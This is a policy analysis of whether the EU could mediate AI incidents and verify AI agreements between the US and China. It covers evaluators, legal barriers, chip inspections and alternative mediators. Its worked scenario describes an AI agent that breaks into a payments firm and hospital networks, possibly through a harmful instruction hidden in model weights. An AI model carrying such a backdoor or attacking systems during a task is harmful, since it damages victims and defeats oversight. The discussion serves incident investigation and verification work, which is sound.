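1. Both governments ask for the EU. The clearest evidence would be matching statements from Washington and Beijing that named the EU and the task. If they preferred secrecy, the presence of European experts at sites in both countries would count almost as much. The EU has neither. It could start smaller by asking to observe a practice run of the US–China incident channel.

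2. One envoy holds one mandate. The evidence would be a decision by the member states with a named person, a budget and an end date. Under the EU treaties a qualified majority can appoint a special representative, but the policy that the representative carries out normally needs unanimity. A two-year mandate would outlast an election in one country, because a new government could not revoke it alone. The EU has no such mandate for AI, and even for Ukraine its leaders chose a team.

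3. European evaluators can test frontier models themselves. The best proof would be a published test in which they found a danger that an American or Chinese developer had missed. The AI Office has had the power to run such tests since August 2026, but no published result has come to light.

4. A law keeps what a mediator learns away from the AI Office. EU aviation law offers a model. Since 2010 it has required accident investigators to be independent, made prevention their only purpose, and restricted other uses of the witness statements they collect. AI mediators have no comparable protection. The EU could add it fairly quickly, since the Council and the Parliament took only about six months to agree on the last amendments to the AI Act.

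5. Neither power can cheaply punish the EU for an unwelcome finding. The evidence would be stockpiles, alternative suppliers and software that Europeans could move from one cloud to another. Europe is a long way from this. The US order that cut off Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. European evaluators in the middle of a test would have lost access too.

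6. The EU accepts the same limits and inspections at home. A large European data centre that admitted both American and Chinese inspectors would be good evidence. The AI Act already binds Mistral, and von der Leyen signed the September call for control of frontier models, which asks companies for mandatory testing before release, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But there is no sign that the EU has offered to open a site. Europe trains few frontier models, so a trial inspection would expose few secrets, though it would also impress the two powers less.

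The third condition depends mostly on staff. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. No public figure for the AI Office's own computing power has been found.

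The office is also still working out its methods. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models, and it has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. It argues that access alone is not enough, because developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and need not disclose those decisions. An American and a Chinese laboratory could both truthfully report that a model had passed, even if they had set themselves very different tests.

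Even so, the EU's legal position is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six of them in binding law. Just two of those six, one in the AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, impose an evaluation duty on the model's developer, and developers usually assess themselves.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together. The AI Office can examine models because it is a regulator, but a mediator behind a legal barrier could not use a regulator's powers and would need the companies' consent to examine their models. The AI Office could lend its engineers to the mediator and receive no information in return. Those engineers would still remember what they had seen, so they would have to stay away from related enforcement cases when they returned, which would be a real loss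 for a unit of about 40.

### A worked incident

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent breaks into a payments company in Shanghai and deletes a day's records. The company traces the traffic to rented servers in Virginia, and Beijing sends an alert through the incident channel. American officials find that a small software firm in Texas rented the servers and that the agent ran on a modified copy of a Chinese open-weight model. The agent had also damaged the networks of two American hospitals. Beijing suspects American intelligence used a Chinese model as a disguise, while Washington suspects the Chinese developer hid a harmful instruction in the weights. The two governments ask a European technical body to establish the facts.

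If Beijing alone had asked, the investigators would have the Shanghai company's records and nothing from Virginia. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains why one side's records are not enough. A victim can see the attack but not the account behind it, while the model's provider has logs for every account but can't efficiently find the right session. After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators identified OpenAI's models as the source only when the two companies' inquiries connected.

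The Europeans would need access to:

- traffic records and copies of the damaged disks from Shanghai and the hospitals;
- the rented servers, with the cloud company's logs and billing records;
- the instructions that the Texas firm gave its agent;
- the Chinese developer's training data and test results.

Investigators would need the logs first, because cloud companies delete many of them after weeks or months. If the 27 governments took two months to agree on a mandate, the logs might already be gone. A standing mandate would avoid that delay.

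The Europeans' conclusions would depend on how much of this they got. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes among investigators who see only a system's inputs and outputs, those who also have its logs, and those who hold the weights and training data. With the Shanghai records alone, the Europeans could say only that the attack came from Virginia, which would seem to confirm Beijing's suspicion. The cloud logs might show that the agent had started on a routine job. The investigators could compare the weights on the server with the published ones to see what someone had changed. Only the training data would help them much in checking Washington's suspicion that the harmful instruction was there before release.

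The investigators would also have to run the original model, because it might attack computers even if no one had tampered with it. Suppose the Texas firm had given its agent 500 ordinary jobs. If the original model attacks someone in 1% of such jobs, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the investigators ran it 300 times and saw no attack, a standard statistical rule would let them be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3/300, or 1%, which would not rule out an accident. To show with the same confidence that the chance of an accident in 500 jobs was below 5%, they would need about 30,000 runs without an attack.

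The 30,000 runs would need little computing power. If each used a million tokens, and the model used 37 billion parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 does, they would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations. A hundred chips, each performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in two and a half days. The AI Office could do this at one of the EU's existing AI data centres. It would have more trouble finding people who could recreate the agent's working conditions closely enough for the results to be informative. If the model had been a closed American one, the tests would have had to run on the developer's machines, with its permission.

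The report should then separate three questions that *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Here, the system was a Chinese model and a Texan firm deployed it. Neither fact establishes whether a government gave an order, and computer evidence may never establish that. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its proposed triggers on ten incidents, including one in which a network linked to Russian military intelligence had fed propaganda into AI training data. National intelligence, journalists and media auditors had exposed that incident, and even complete data from AI developers would have missed it. European investigators would do better to leave open the question of who commanded the deployment than to guess.

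The remaining conditions would matter once the investigators had found something. The Chinese developer's files might show that it had seen this behaviour in its own tests and not reported it, even though it sells the model in Europe. Its lawyers would have refused to hand over those files without a legal barrier keeping them from the AI Office. But the AI Office would then have to discover the problem independently, and Europeans might keep using a risky model in the meantime. The barrier would therefore need an exception for immediate danger, agreed with the United States and China beforehand.

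If the investigators concluded that the Texas firm had been careless with a badly tested Chinese model, neither government would welcome the finding. Washington could respond by delaying chip licences, and Beijing by delaying magnet shipments. Both would also notice how Europe behaved if the investigation led to a server in Frankfurt. If German authorities withheld the logs on security grounds, the Americans and the Chinese could do the same next time.

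### What inspectors could check now

An agreement to limit training would require routine checks rather than a single inquiry. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of large numbers of chips follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. The table covers the main verification methods, and its last column is a judgment about what Europeans could add.

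| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | What Europe could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Declared chips are where the owner says they are | Now, with access to the site | Inspectors |
| Signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | About a year | Servers, if both powers allow them nearby |
| Cameras and checks at the gates | Nobody has moved chips in or out | Under two years | Cameras and inspectors |
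| Satellite images | A large data centre exists | Now | Little that the two powers lack |
| Records of network traffic | A data centre did only its declared work | Still in research | Research and equipment |
| Model evaluations | What a model can do | Now, with access to the model | Evaluators |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Someone has broken the rules | Now, but uncertain | Interviewers and a safe place to report |

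*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Inspectors can also be fooled. According to a 2026 indictment, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and set up dummy servers with serial-number stickers for an inspection, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work.

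Measuring signal delay can show roughly where a chip is without a site visit. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server and a chip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, and American and Chinese companies control those keys. Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods to enforce American export controls, although they think the same methods could later support an international agreement. Beijing might reasonably worry that a European inventory of its chips would end up in Washington.

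Hidden sites are harder to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a site could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a high limit on training, but would be nearly useless for enforcing a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before other controls do, as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has matched only about 15% of them to specific buildings.

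A trusted outsider could add most by checking what happens inside declared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which inspectors record a short mathematical fingerprint of all the data going in and out, with the time. If they later ask about a particular day, the operator has to show that its declared work produces the same fingerprints. The inspectors can catch a false declaration without keeping the secret data. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, but expect cheats to get round the ones that rely on chips and sensors until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are closest to ready, though a European office could do little to protect a whistleblower in China.

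*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a cruder alternative. Under its draft treaty, operators must switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, and inspectors then confirm that they stay off. Confirming that chips are off requires far less expertise, and Europeans could do it now, but the United States and China would have to accept much stricter terms than any they have discussed.

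### Other candidates

Several others could try to do these jobs. None is known to have a request from both powers to mediate on AI.

| Condition | Switzerland | Singapore | United Kingdom | Gulf states | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by both | Both used it for trade talks in 2025 | Good relations with both | Both used it for trade talks in 2025; close US ally | Good relations with both | China supportive, US opposed |
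| One mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate governments | No mandate to mediate |
| Own evaluators | University researchers | Small safety institute | Strongest of the group | Engineers, but little public record of testing | 40 experts, no laboratory |
| Barrier to enforcement | Little to separate | Little to separate | Institute is not a regulator | State ties to AI companies | No enforcement powers |
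| Protection from retaliation | Weak | Weak | Weak towards the US | Weak on chips | Relies on members' dues |
| Same limits at home | Cheap to accept | Signed the September call | Would affect Google DeepMind | UAE and Bahrain signed; costly for their data centres | Not applicable |
| Plans for 2027 | Hosts an AI summit in Geneva | Chairs the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN | Chairs the G20 | No relevant plan has come to light | Second Dialogue, in New York |

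The United Kingdom has the best evaluators. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and in 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an Anthropic model before release. CFG contrasts this expertise with an EU AI Office that has a "limited mandate, independence, and budget". The British government also persuaded the United States and China to sign the declaration of its 2023 AI summit. But Britain shares intelligence with Washington more closely than the EU as a whole does, so Beijing would have at least as much reason to doubt Britain as to doubt the EU. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI security, defence and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

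Switzerland has nearly the opposite strengths. It is outside NATO and can appoint an envoy without asking 26 other governments. The Geneva summit will give it a natural occasion to offer to do more than host. But it is still vulnerable to pressure. In August 2025 Washington imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which it later agreed to reduce to 15%. Singapore and the Gulf states have good access to both capitals but depend on American chips.

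The two UN bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, are the most inclusive options but the least suited to an urgent inquiry. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel summarises existing evidence in annual reports and does not deal with military AI, while the Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others exchange views. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel's scientists could still help agree on definitions for a smaller team to use.

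These candidates could work together. A Swiss envoy could carry messages while evaluators from Britain, Singapore and the EU did the technical work, so the EU would not have to meet the second condition. The team would still lack anyone Beijing regarded as a friend. Menninga's findings on civil wars suggest adding such a member and keeping the team small.

### Leading a coalition instead

Some writers think the EU should spend its effort on something other than mediation. CERRE advises it to ease its direct control over AI somewhat, use competition law to spread power among more companies, and work out a common approach with the middle powers, rather than copy the American or Chinese "digital empire". Brookings, which focuses more on industry, wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to share the cost of large training runs and computing, and to buy AI systems from one another for hospitals, power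 grids and ports, where buyers care about who controls a system. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years. By comparison, five American companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

A coalition on safety already exists in outline. Twenty countries and the European Commission were on the first list of signatories to the September call. Besides testing, the call asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. On 9 November six governments, including France, the Netherlands and Finland, signed a declaration in Paris with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of results, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).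 Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027.

A coalition suits the EU better than mediation because it needs no invitation from Washington or Beijing and members can join one at a time. European interests, which would be a conflict of interest for a mediator, are a reason to take part in a coalition. But it would still be exposed to retaliation. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip exports or use security ties to discourage members. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The main target was apparently China's World AI Cooperation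 Organization, but the wording could also cover a European-led group. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

The EU led and brokered at the same time in the climate talks. Whether it could do both on AI depends on the coalition's purpose. If members agreed to keep Chinese equipment out of their power grids, as the Brookings plan might lead them to, Beijing would see the EU as a competitor. If they demanded that both powers limit AI training, the EU would be a party to the negotiations and could hardly carry offers between the other two.

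A coalition could train people to evaluate AI models, try out inspections in its own data centres and publish the methods. The United States and China could both use the results without accepting the EU as a mediator, because a good test works for anyone who runs it. An incident inquiry would need the same evaluators. For Beijing to trust the tests, Chinese engineers would have to help design them or at least repeat them. The Paris declaration is still open for signature, but no Chinese company or institute was among the first to sign.
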